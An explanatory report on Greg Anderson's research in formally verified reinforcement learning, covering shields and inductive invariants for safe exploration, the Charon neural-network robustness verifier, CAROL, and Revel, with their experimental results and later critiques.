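# Greg Anderson's work on formally verified safe exploration in reinforcement learning

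## Who Greg Anderson is and the problem he works on

Greg Anderson is an assistant professor of computer science at Reed College in Portland, Oregon. He applies formal verification to machine learning. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its requirements on every possible input, including those that testing might miss, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. Much of his work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to control something such as a car or a robot. He looks for ways to keep the agent out of danger while it is still learning.

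Anderson took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and mathematics at the University of Virginia, according to Reed College's *Faculty Profiles*. In his doctoral dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (2023), he credits three people with turning him towards research: John Knight, his first research mentor, and César Muñoz and Aaron Dutle, who introduced him to formal methods at NASA. The NASA group was studying the algorithm that encodes and decodes the positions aircraft broadcast to one another. According to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, the group proved that the published requirements did not guarantee correct decoding, even with perfect arithmetic, and that a tighter set did. Anderson wrote the 2021 journal paper on that analysis with five others.

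He then did his PhD at the University of Texas at Austin under Isil Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri. He completed it in May 2023 and was teaching at Reed by that autumn. He also supervises student work there on safe reinforcement learning, including Gabriel Sasu's thesis on self-driving cars, the subject of Reed College's *Training Self-Driving Cars to Navigate Neighborhoods* (2025).

Anderson gives practical reasons for his research. In his dissertation, he writes that engineers have put neural networks into self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and medical diagnosis, although such networks are "extremely difficult to interpret or analyze" and a tiny change in input can drastically alter their output. Anyone who wants to use them where failure has serious consequences needs a way to constrain them. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson,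 Verma and colleagues add that a failure of reinforcement learning in such a setting can kill people, and that provable safety could make the technique usable in robotics and autonomous driving. They also warn that a user who describes the environment or the safety requirement wrongly may feel "an unwarranted sense of security". Anderson's published views concern the safety of particular systems like these, not the wider risks of AI.

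### Two strategies

Anderson pursues two strategies in the dissertation. One is to analyse the neural network directly, as Anderson does with Charon (2019), a tool that proves that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. The other is to enforce safety from outside the network, without analysing it. A shield, a simpler and more cautious controller, runs alongside the network and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. The shield would probably perform worse than the network on its own, but a verifier can check it.

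The direct strategy takes a lot of computation in reinforcement learning, because the network changes throughout training and a verifier would have to start again after each change. Anderson and his co-authors report that the best tools of 2020 could not verify any network from their test problems within half an hour. A symbolic policy is a short program or formula, such as a handful of if-then rules, that a verifier can check quickly enough to be useful. Anderson calls a neural network combined with a symbolic policy a neurosymbolic policy. His later systems belong to this second line of work. Revel (2020) starts from a given description of the environment, while Spice (2023) and Ramps (2026) learn one.

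### A car that must not crash while it learns

In a simple example, a car drives along a straight road with an obstacle ahead. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*. At each step the agent observes the state and chooses an action, here how hard to accelerate or brake. The car then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that might be higher the farther the car has travelled. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to raise the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

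That sum does not include the obstacle, so the designer has to mark some states as unsafe, in this case every state with *d* ≤ 0, and find a way to keep the car out of them.

Subtracting points for a crash cannot prevent the first crashes, because training changes the network in response to rewards the agent has already received, and there is no penalty until the car hits something. The agent can still crash again after that, because the network has to generalise from one collision at one speed to all the others while the agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn.

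Experiments support this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a block, with a penalty for hitting a wall. The car's reward rose during training, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. Anderson and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm a penalty for safety violations and ran it on ten control problems. It entered unsafe states in eight of them, including a simulated road where it did so more than 1,100 times per training run on average. Larger penalties can also hurt performance. In a small grid world tested by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent facing a large penalty never earned as much reward as agents trained in other ways.

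A more refined method adjusts the penalty as training proceeds. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) the probability that a drive under π ends in a crash. The designer sets a limit δ on C(π), and the algorithm maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − δ),

raising the multiplier λ when the crash rate exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. Sasu's thesis concerns this technique of Lagrange multipliers. Anderson's lecture slides, *Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, label the result "safety at convergence", which is a fair description of its limits. The price of a crash goes up because the policy has been crashing too often, so the car may be safe at the end of training and dangerous for much of the way there.

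Safe exploration is the stricter aim of avoiding unsafe states during training as well as afterwards. A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₙ and gathers data by running each one. If training takes place on a real road, each policy controls a real car. Anderson therefore requires C(πᵢ) ≤ δ for every policy in the sequence, whereas ordinary safe reinforcement learning requires it only of πₙ.

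### What kind of guarantee

Most methods offer a probabilistic guarantee, with δ small but above zero. If δ is one in a thousand and training takes 10,000 drives, the requirement still allows about ten crashes, which may be tolerable for a toy robot. Anderson and his co-authors argue that in applications such as autonomous robotics, even an improbable unsafe action can set off a chain of failures. They ask for a worst-case guarantee, meaning a proof that no unsafe state is reachable under any behaviour the environment model allows.

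An environment model describes how the state changes after each action. For a worst-case proof, the model gives the set of all possible next states without their probabilities. Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second each second on a dry road, but only 5 on a wet one. The model then includes every value from 5 upwards, and the proof has to succeed at 5 even if rain is rare, so the car drives cautiously. The guarantee holds only if the model includes what actually happens, so it doesn't cover ice, where the brakes might manage only 2.

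A method can offer either kind of guarantee for the final policy alone or for the whole of training. Constrained policy optimisation, published by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, is designed to keep the agent safe throughout training, but only in expectation. A 2019 method by He Zhu and colleagues proves a shield safe in the worst case, but builds the shield after training has finished. Anderson wanted worst-case safety during training. He achieves it only when given a correct model of the environment; when the system has to learn the model, his guarantee is probabilistic.

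### Proofs that cover every state

Distance and speed vary continuously, so no verifier can check the car's states one at a time. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, computes with sets that contain every possible value. The simplest such sets are intervals. If the obstacle is between 50 and 52 metres away and the car is travelling at a steady speed between 9 and 11 metres per second, then one second later the distance lies in

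[50, 52] − [9, 11] = [50 − 11, 52 − 9] = [39, 43].

That one subtraction covers infinitely many cases, and none of them is a crash because the whole interval is above zero. However, the result can be imprecise. If the speed rose in step with the distance, from 9 at 50 metres to 11 at 52, the true answer would always be 41 metres, and the intervals would still give 39 to 43. This imprecision can stop a verifier from proving that a safe system is safe, but it cannot make the verifier accept an unsafe one, because the interval always contains the true answer.

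Repeating the calculation second by second covers only as many seconds as the verifier has patience for. A proof for all time usually relies on an inductive invariant, a set of states φ that satisfies three conditions:

- φ contains every starting state;
- from any state in φ, every possible next state is also in φ;
- φ contains no unsafe state.

A system that starts inside such a set can never leave it, and so can never become unsafe. For the car, we can use the set of states from which it can still stop before the obstacle. Requiring only *d* > 0, meaning that the car has not yet hit the obstacle, is not enough, because a car one metre away at 20 metres per second meets that condition but is about to crash. With brakes that reduce speed by at least 5 metres per second each second, a car at speed *v* needs at most *v*²/10 metres to stop, so let φ be all the states with *d* > *v*²/10. Under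 the policy "brake fully", a car in φ stays in φ, because the distance it may need to stop shrinks at least as fast as the distance it has left. As long as the car also starts in φ, all three conditions hold.

A shield can be built on this. The network proposes an action, and a safety monitor computes where that action could lead to decide whether the shield must step in. Say the car is 70 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and the network proposes to hold that speed for a second. The car would then be 50 metres away and would need 40 to stop, so the monitor allows the action. A second later the network makes the same proposal. This time the car would end up 30 metres away, still needing 40, so the shield brakes instead and the car stops at least 10 metres short. Shielding suits safe exploration so well because this argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, and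 so holds even for a network with random weights at the start of training.

### Shielding before 2020

Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for software that responds continuously to its surroundings, and the 2017 paper on the simulated car adapted them to reinforcement learning. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and supplies a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment acts, the controller responds, and the controller loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield forbids only actions that could lead out of that set.

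One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, during which the outflow may be zero. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Looking ahead in this way also worked for the car driving round the block. That shield took two seconds to compute and used only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. It prevented every crash, and the car learned faster than it had without a shield.

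Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, described the physics with differential equations and, before training, used a theorem prover to prove that a set of control choices was safe. The agent then learns which of these choices is best. During training, one monitor restricts the agent to the choices proved safe, while another compares each observed movement with the equations. If they don't match, the proof no longer applies and the agent may choose any action. In their experiments, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the agent for returning to conditions that the equations described. This reduced the number of unsafe states but was not proved to keep the agent safe.

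Both methods fix the definition of what is safe before learning begins. Anderson and colleagues objected in 2020 that monitors built in advance are "blind to the internal state of the learner". A shield designed around one cautious way of driving can keep blocking a better way that the network discovers later, even if it is also safe. They also noted that researchers had used these methods only with simple, finite sets of actions, whereas a brake pedal can take any position between up and down.

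## Charon: proving that a neural network resists small input changes

In a well-known example, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda makes a neural network label it a gibbon. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presented Charon, which takes a range of permitted changes and tries either to find one that alters the label or to prove that none does.

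A classifier N takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each possible label and answers with the highest-scoring one. A robustness property is a pair (I, K), where I is a region of inputs around some example and K is the label they should all receive. The network is locally robust on I if

N(x)_K > N(x)_j for every x in I and every label j ≠ K.

The definition covers only the inputs in I, so a proof for one photograph tells us nothing about the next. We can restate it using the margin, which is the score of K minus the best score among the other labels:

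F(x) = N(x)_K − max_{j≠K} N(x)_j.

The network is robust on I exactly when F is positive everywhere in I.

### Searching for a failure and searching for a proof

A small network from the paper shows why this can be hard to prove. Its input is a single number x, and its two hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2x + 1). The max(0, ·) operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called a ReLU. The score for label 0 is 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, and the score for label 1 is −h₁ + h₂ + 2. At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3 (the paper misprints the first as 1), so the network outputs label 1.

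The network is robust for label 1 on the region [−1, 1]. On this region, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ ranges from 0 to 3, so the scores are h₂ + 1 and h₂ + 2. The margin is therefore always 1.

We can test a property like this by using gradient descent to search for a counterexample, moving x step by step in whichever direction lowers the margin. This is fast, but it can miss counterexamples. Suppose we widen the region to [−1, 2]. The property is now false, because at x = 2 the scores are 8 and 6. But the margin is flat at 1 for every x up to 1, so a search that starts at the midpoint, 0.5, has no slope to follow and stays there.

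Abstract interpretation, by contrast, can fail to prove a true property. On the original region [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts the first score in [1, 4] and the second in [2, 5]. These ranges overlap because interval arithmetic does not track that both scores rise and fall with the same *a*, so the calculation proves nothing. Cutting the region into five equal pieces solves the problem, because *a* then varies by at most 0.8 within a piece, less than the margin of 1. With four pieces, the ranges can still touch.

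This example needs no cutting if we use zonotopes. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so the calculation tracks how quantities that depend on the same unknown vary together. Both scores contain the same expression for *a*, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving a margin of exactly 1.

Zonotopes take more computation than intervals, and they also lose precision when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. One remedy is to use several zonotopes at once. Anderson and colleagues give a second small network, with two inputs, where a single zonotope includes a point that the network can't output, at which both scores are 1.2. Using two zonotopes, one for each side of the ReLU's bend, excludes that point and makes it possible to prove the property.

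### How Charon combines them

Charon alternates between the two kinds of search:

1. Use gradient descent to look for the lowest margin in I, and call the best point found x\*.
2. If F(x\*) ≤ 0, return x\* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose an abstract domain, meaning the kind of set to compute with (intervals or zonotopes, and how many), and attempt a proof. If it succeeds, report that the property holds.
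4. If it fails, cut I in two and start again on each piece.

On the widened region [−1, 2], a search from the middle finds nothing, and the proof must fail because the property is false. If Charon then cuts the region at 0.5, it can prove the left piece with zonotopes. On the right piece, the search starts at 1.25, where the margin slopes downwards, and reaches the counterexample at 2. Cutting therefore helps Charon find counterexamples as well as proofs.

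Steps 3 and 4 require decisions that nobody knows how to make well by hand. Charon bases them on four measurements: the distance from x\* to the centre of the region, the margin at x\*, the steepness of the network's output there and the average width of the region. It multiplies these by a matrix of weights, θ, and the result determines the decisions. They include whether to cut the widest input dimension or the one with most influence on the score of K, and where to place the cut between the centre and x\*.

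Anderson and his co-authors learned θ from 12 robustness properties of a network used in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They scored each candidate θ by the total time Charon needed, counting any property still unsolved after 700 seconds as 1,400. Because this score has no useful gradient and each trial is slow, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the most promising θ to try next. They conjecture that 12 aircraft problems were enough to learn a θ that also guides decisions about images because θ works from so few measurements.

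Charon is sound, meaning that if it reports a proof, every input in I receives label K. This follows because the pieces together cover I, and the set computed for each piece includes every output the network could produce there. Soundness doesn't depend on the choices made using θ, since a poor choice only wastes time.

The loop as listed might never end, however, because gradient descent could keep missing a counterexample as the pieces shrink. Anderson and his co-authors therefore replace the test in step 2 with F(x\*) ≤ δ, for some small positive δ. They prove that Charon then always terminates, provided that every cut shrinks the region by at least a fixed factor and that the computed set of outputs is never wider than a fixed multiple of the region. They also prove delta-completeness, which means that if Charon does not verify a property, it returns a point whose margin is at most δ.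 Charon can raise a false alarm, because that point might still have the right label, but it cannot give a false proof. The user can make δ as small as they like.

### Results in 2019

The evaluation used 602 problems on seven networks, which classified either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR). Six were fully connected and the seventh was convolutional. The largest fully connected network had nine layers of up to 200 neurons and under half a million parameters. In each problem, every pixel above a certain brightness could take any value up to the maximum while the others stayed fixed. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

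The first comparison was with AI², a 2018 tool that also uses abstract interpretation but requires the user to choose the domain. Charon solved 59.7% more problems than a version of AI² that used up to 64 zonotopes at once, and 84.7% more than a version that used one. Some of that difference comes from false properties, which AI² cannot refute. On problems that both tools solved, Charon was about six times as fast as the 64-zonotope version but only 1.12 times as fast as the single-zonotope version. Anderson and his co-authors did not have access to the original AI², so they tested their own reimplementation, which used the same abstract interpretation library as Charon.

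They also tested two other tools that can prove and refute properties. They left out the convolutional network because neither tool supported it. Reluplex (2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. ReluVal computes with symbolic intervals, whose endpoints are formulas in the inputs, and splits regions using a handwritten rule. Charon solved 16.6 times as many problems as Reluplex and 2.6 times as many as ReluVal. It refuted 123 properties, while Reluplex refuted one and ReluVal none, which is good evidence for including gradient descent.

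The evidence that learning θ helps is weaker. Of the properties that hold and that Charon solved, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70%, and the authors credit the learned strategy for the difference. But the two tools also use different abstract domains, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning. Running Charon with a handwritten rule would have been a cleaner test.

### Neural network verification in 2026

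Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Charon was not among the 2026 entrants. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won that year. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished close behind.

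The leading tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and run on graphics processors. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's value between two linear functions, which, like zonotopes, keep some of the relationships between quantities. Branch and bound splits a problem when the bounds are too loose to settle it. It can divide the input region, as Charon does, or split a single ReLU into two cases, positive input and negative input. α,β-CROWN also tightens its bounds by gradient ascent, whereas Charon uses gradients to look for counterexamples and guide its choices.

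The networks are also much larger than in 2019, although size turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
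| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Some of the VGG-16 problems alter only a single pixel, which makes them easier than the size of the network suggests. The transformers are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had also removed the problems that simple methods could solve. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is somewhat uncertain because the benchmark contains few false properties that could expose an unsound tool, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

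Even α,β-CROWN received one such penalty. A sound algorithm can have a faulty implementation, and many algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

### CAROL: robustness over many steps

Local robustness concerns a single output, but a robot acts repeatedly, and one misreading changes every state that follows. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) addressed this in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* with CAROL, which trains a control policy together with a certificate of its robustness. A policy is robust if an adversary who can shift each number the agent observes by up to ε, without changing the true state, cannot reduce the policy's expected total reward by more than a chosen amount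 Δ.

CAROL learns an environment model from the agent's experience and uses it to compute a lower bound on the reward. At each step, it widens the current state by ε into a set that covers everything the agent might observe, and passes that set through the policy to get the possible actions. It then passes the states and actions through the model and widens the result to allow for the model's error. The bound is the lowest total reward in the resulting sets.

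The paper illustrates this with an agent that starts at state 1 and always chooses an action equal to the state it observes. The reward and the average next state both equal the current state plus the action. Over two steps, the agent earns 6 without interference. If the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the next state in [1.5, 2.5]. The second action then lies in [1, 3], and the total reward in [4, 8]. This chain of intervals is the certificate, and it proves that the expected reward cannot fall below 4.

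During training, CAROL adds a penalty for the gap between the ordinary reward and the lower bound, and adjusts the penalty's weight with a Lagrange multiplier. Interval arithmetic is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce the gap directly.

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots. It achieved better certified bounds than SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, two existing methods for robust reinforcement learning that consider only one step at a time, and performed comparably under simulated attacks. On a four-legged robot called Ant, CAROL averaged a reward of 5,362 under attack, compared with 5,327 for SA-PPO and 406 for the algorithm CAROL builds on. On a walking robot, CAROL did worse than SA-PPO, with 3,774 against 4,444.

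The attacks shifted observations by 0.05 or 0.075, but the main certificates cover shifts of only up to 1/255, or about 0.004. They also cover only short stretches of behaviour. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps, but the bounds were already poor at 10 steps for Ant and at 20 for another robot, HalfCheetah.

The certificate also depends on the learned model. Yang and colleagues assume that random noise in the environment follows a normal distribution that does not vary with the state or action, and that the model's error stays within a known limit with probability at least 1 − δ_E at each step. If CAROL averages its bound over N sampled runs of T steps to get R̂, they prove that the true worst-case reward R satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

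R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T)·C,

where Var is the variance of the bound between runs and C is a constant that depends on the horizon and on how wrong the model can be. More samples shrink the second term but do nothing for the third. In the experiments 1 − δ_E was 0.9, so over 10 steps the theorem guarantees only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the error stays within its limit throughout. The certified figures that Yang and colleagues report are values of R̂, before either correction.

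CAROL's certificate concerns the reward of the finished policy. It does not stop the agent from entering unsafe states while it learns.

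## Revel: safe exploration with a given model of the environment

Revel, which Anderson built with Abhinav Verma, Isil Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri, keeps an agent out of unsafe states throughout training, as long as the user supplies a correct worst-case model of the environment. Training with Revel calls a verifier thousands of times. Verifying the network each time would take too long, since Anderson and colleagues failed to verify one within half an hour, even on one of their simpler test problems. Revel therefore verifies only the shield.

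### Why the network cannot cause a violation

Revel's policy h combines a neural network f, a shield g and a set of states φ, which the verifier has proved to be an inductive invariant of g. In state s,

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

Here P#(s, a) is the set of all next states that the environment model allows after action a. The test P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ is the safety monitor.

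Suppose the agent is somewhere in φ. If the network's action passes the test, every possible next state is in φ. If it fails, the shield acts, and the next state is in φ because φ is an invariant of the shield. The agent starts in φ and φ contains no unsafe states, so the agent is always safe, regardless of f.

One example is a point that moves along a line. Its position x changes according to x′ = x + a + w, where a is the action and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The point starts within 0.5 of zero, and every position with |x| > 1 is unsafe. The shield g(x) = −0.5x halves the distance to zero, before the disturbance is added. From anywhere in [−0.8, 0.8], it leads to a position in [−0.5, 0.5], so [−0.8, 0.8] is an invariant.

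Suppose the network proposes an action of 0.05 at x = 0.6. The next position lies in [0.55, 0.75], which is inside the invariant, so the monitor allows the action. If the network proposes 0.2 instead, the next position lies in [0.7, 0.9]. All of those positions are safe, but some are outside the invariant, so the monitor rejects the action and the shield applies −0.3.

A different proof would have let the network proceed, because [−1, 1] is also a valid invariant for the same shield. The shield takes every state in that interval into [−0.6, 0.6]. With this invariant, the monitor allows anything up to 0.3, including 0.2. A method that fixed the invariant [−0.8, 0.8] before training would keep blocking 0.2, whereas Revel revises both the shield and its invariant as the network learns.

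### Lift, update and project

Revel adapts Propel, a 2019 system by Verma and others that learns symbolic policies without regard to safety. The user supplies a first shield and an invariant for it. Revel then repeats three steps:

1. Lift: train a neural network to imitate the shield, and combine network, shield and invariant into a policy h.
2. Update: improve the network by gradient descent while h controls the agent, leaving the shield and the invariant alone.
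3. Project: find a new shield that imitates h as closely as possible and that the verifier can prove safe, together with a new invariant.

The system stays safe even if the network imitates the shield badly in the first step. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer suspected otherwise, but dropped the objection after Anderson and colleagues replied that safety depends only on g and φ.

Projection is the hard step. Revel's shields are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and use one linear formula in each. To improve a shield, Revel picks a region, cuts it in two with a plane and fits a new formula to each half. It keeps the change if the new shield is closer to h. On the line, a cut at x = 0 would allow different formulas for positions on the left and right.

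Fitting a formula by ordinary gradient descent could produce an unsafe shield, so before each step Revel draws a box around the current parameters, large enough to contain any step it might take. It searches the box for unsafe shields and trims them off until abstract interpretation can prove that every remaining shield is safe. It then takes a step of projected gradient descent, moving the new parameters to the nearest point in the trimmed box if they fall outside it.

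Suppose shields have the form g(x) = b − 0.5x, starting from b = 0, and the reward is highest near x = 1. The network has learned to push the point to the right, so imitating it raises b, say to 0.5. From a position in [−1, 1], such a shield can move the point as far as 0.5 + |b| + 0.1 from zero, so [−1, 1] is an invariant only if |b| is at most 0.4. Revel would therefore move b back to 0.4. The new shield steers towards 0.8 instead of 0 and disrupts the network much less. At x = 0.9, the old shield would move the point to about 0.45, while the new one would move it to about 0.85.

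Revel draws a new box at every step, so the verifier only has to cover what Anderson calls "a thin tube of policies" around the descent path. Once it has a new shield, Revel keeps enlarging the invariant as long as the verifier can still prove it.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, particularly liked this part of the design. Shah argues that machine learning scales well partly because a network can ignore the vast majority of possible inputs. Fitting the shield to the current policy keeps that advantage, which a shield built once to cover every state loses.

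### How good the shields become

Anderson and his co-authors also prove a regret bound, which limits how much worse the shields are on average than the best safe one. Let J be the expected cost of a policy (the negative of its return), g₁, …, g_T the shields from T rounds, and g\* the best safe policy of the same symbolic form. Then

E[(1/T) Σ J(gₜ)] − J(g\*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

On the right-hand side, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their sampling bias, and ε is the error in the projection step. L limits how sharply the gradient of J can change, and ζ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes at any given step. More rounds of training shrink only the 1/T term.

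The last term grows with ζ because the network does not influence the action when the shield acts, so that step gives no information about how to improve the network. Anderson and his co-authors reported that the shield intervened in up to 20% of steps early in training, but typically in none by the end.

The proof of this term in Anderson's dissertation has a gap because it drops a constant that does not shrink with ζ, but the gap looks repairable. The missing part of the gradient comes only from steps where the shield acts, and each of those steps contributes a bounded amount under the theorem's assumptions. The error is therefore still at most proportional to ζ, though with a different constant.

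Shah wondered why the authors accepted this bias when an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, would avoid it. The analysis assumes on-policy learning, but Anderson based Revel's code on an implementation of DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, so the bias may have mattered less in the experiments.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes J is convex, meaning that the value of J for a blend of two policies is never higher than the same blend of their J values. Neural policies do not generally meet this condition. For example, a robot can reach its goal by passing an obstacle on either the left or the right, but the average of those two policies runs into it. One of Revel's test problems has this structure. The bound is therefore useful for understanding what slows learning, but it does not guarantee good performance on such problems. The safety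 proof does not assume convexity.

### Ten control problems

The experiments covered ten simulated problems: a car that must rock to climb out of a valley, four versions of driving to a destination under a speed limit, two versions of a robot avoiding an obstacle, a pendulum, adaptive cruise control, and a lap around an obstacle and back to the start. Revel built five new shields at even intervals during each run, and Anderson and his co-authors ran every problem with five random seeds.

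Anderson and his colleagues compared Revel with two learning algorithms that offer no proof of safety. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the return that each action leads to, then adjusts the first towards actions with higher estimates. DDPG ignores safety, so they added a penalty for violations. CPO (constrained policy optimisation), by Achiam and colleagues, considers only policies close to the current one, as Anderson's slides for *Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* illustrate. It picks the best of those that it estimates will respect the safety limit, though the estimate can be wrong.

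CPO entered unsafe states in eight of the ten problems, as many as DDPG. Revel never did. These are the average numbers of safety violations per training run on three of the problems:

| Problem | DDPG | CPO | Revel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906.0 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4.0 | 673.0 | 0 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to CPO. Anderson lowered its tolerance for violations from 25 to 1, but that setting still permits an average of one violation per episode. A cruise control run had at least 1,000 episodes, so CPO's 673 crashes there were within the limit, although it far exceeded the limit on the pendulum.

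Enforcing safety reduced Revel's performance only slightly. It matched or beat DDPG on seven problems, and it beat CPO on four and did slightly worse on two.

Anderson and his coauthors also tested whether updating the shield helps by comparing Revel with a version that kept its first shield throughout. The full system achieved a lower cost on four of the ten problems, by a wide margin on two of them (the valley and one of the roads). In cruise control, Revel's car closed the gap to the car in front faster and braked later than the car with the fixed shield, without crashing. On the other six problems, updating the shield brought no clear gain.

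The updates are also slow. Building shields took an average of 87% of the training time on eight of the ten problems. It took under 10% on the other two, cruise control and the pendulum, which have simple safety requirements, so the average over all ten was about 71%. The share was highest on a noisy road in two dimensions, where Revel spent 16 minutes training the network and seven hours building five shields. The meta-reviewer of the Revel paper called slow updates "a major drawback" but still recommended acceptance.

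### What the proof depends on

The user has to provide a worst-case model, a first shield and a safety requirement, and the proof is only as good as these.

Anderson and his co-authors wrote piecewise linear models of all ten problems by hand. Where the physics involved sines and cosines, they enclosed the curves between straight upper and lower bounds. One NeurIPS reviewer thought it "very unrealistic" to assume that such a model would be available for real problems. The team replied that a model needs to contain only worst-case limits, which people can often write by hand. Their cruise control model, for example, restricts only how hard the cars can brake and accelerate.

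If the model leaves something out, the monitor can approve a dangerous action. Suppose the disturbance on the line can reach 0.2, but the model bounds it at 0.1. With [−1, 1] as the invariant, the monitor allows an action of 0.3 at x = 0.6, and the point can end up at 1.1. The safety proof is correct for the model but doesn't apply to the real system.

The first shield can be very simple. In one of the obstacle problems, it never moves the robot. That works for a robot on the floor, but an aircraft has no equally simple way to stay safe, so someone would have to design and verify a controller before training could begin.

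The experiments also proved less than Anderson's definition of safety requires, which is that a verified policy never reaches an unsafe state. The ten test problems used a bounded version, in which an agent starting from any state in φ cannot become unsafe within a fixed number of steps. A policy can meet the bounded version and still become unsafe later. On the line, for example, the weak shield g(x) = −0.05x keeps the point safe for seven steps from any starting position, but eight disturbances of 0.1 in the same direction could carry it to 1.005. Episodes lasted 100 or 200 steps in most of the experiments, and a bound as long as an episode covers everything that happens in training, but not a robot that keeps running afterwards.

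### Later comparisons and criticism

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reran Revel on five problems. Isil Dillig co-wrote both this paper and the Revel paper, so the test is not fully independent, but the results are unfavorable to Revel. The paper compares Revel with two forms of model predictive shielding, which checks an action by simulating whether a backup policy could still recover after it. The newer form, DMPS, also plans a recovery that earns reward.

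On a straight road, Revel's average return was 9.7, while both rivals scored 22.7. On the valley problem it scored 11.4, against 81.2 for DMPS and 85.1 for the older form. On one obstacle problem, Revel's shield intervened 33.8 times per episode, while the rivals' shields never intervened. The paper concludes that both rivals consistently outperform Revel, although Revel scored higher on that obstacle problem (9.3) than the older form (−1.8). Revel's returns varied widely between its five runs, so some runs probably went well and others failed. The rivals had an advantage because they require a perfect model that predicts exactly one next state, while Revel can work with a range of next states.

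Two papers from 2026 question how much shielding achieves. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write that neurosymbolic methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". They are mainly concerned with safety certificates that are themselves neural networks. Revel avoids that problem by using piecewise linear shields, but building them takes hours, which is the same kind of burden. Marzari and colleagues also observe that researchers have demonstrated shielding mostly on small problems with discrete states and actions. Revel handles continuous states and actions, but its test problems are still small.

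In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) point out that a shield must stay in place after training, and propose learning policies simple enough to verify, in the form of decision trees. When verification fails, their system works backwards from the failure to earlier states and starts new training episodes there. In 53 of 60 runs on a version of the valley problem, it produced a policy that needs no shield, because it provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. However, nothing protects the agent while it is learning, so VESPA is an alternative to Revel only when training takes place in simulation. It also needs a known model, and its proofs cover only a limited number of steps.

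Another result from König and colleagues supports Anderson's preference for proof over testing. A policy for balancing a pole on a cart had a nearly perfect average return, but it failed from 12 of the 100 million starting positions they sampled.

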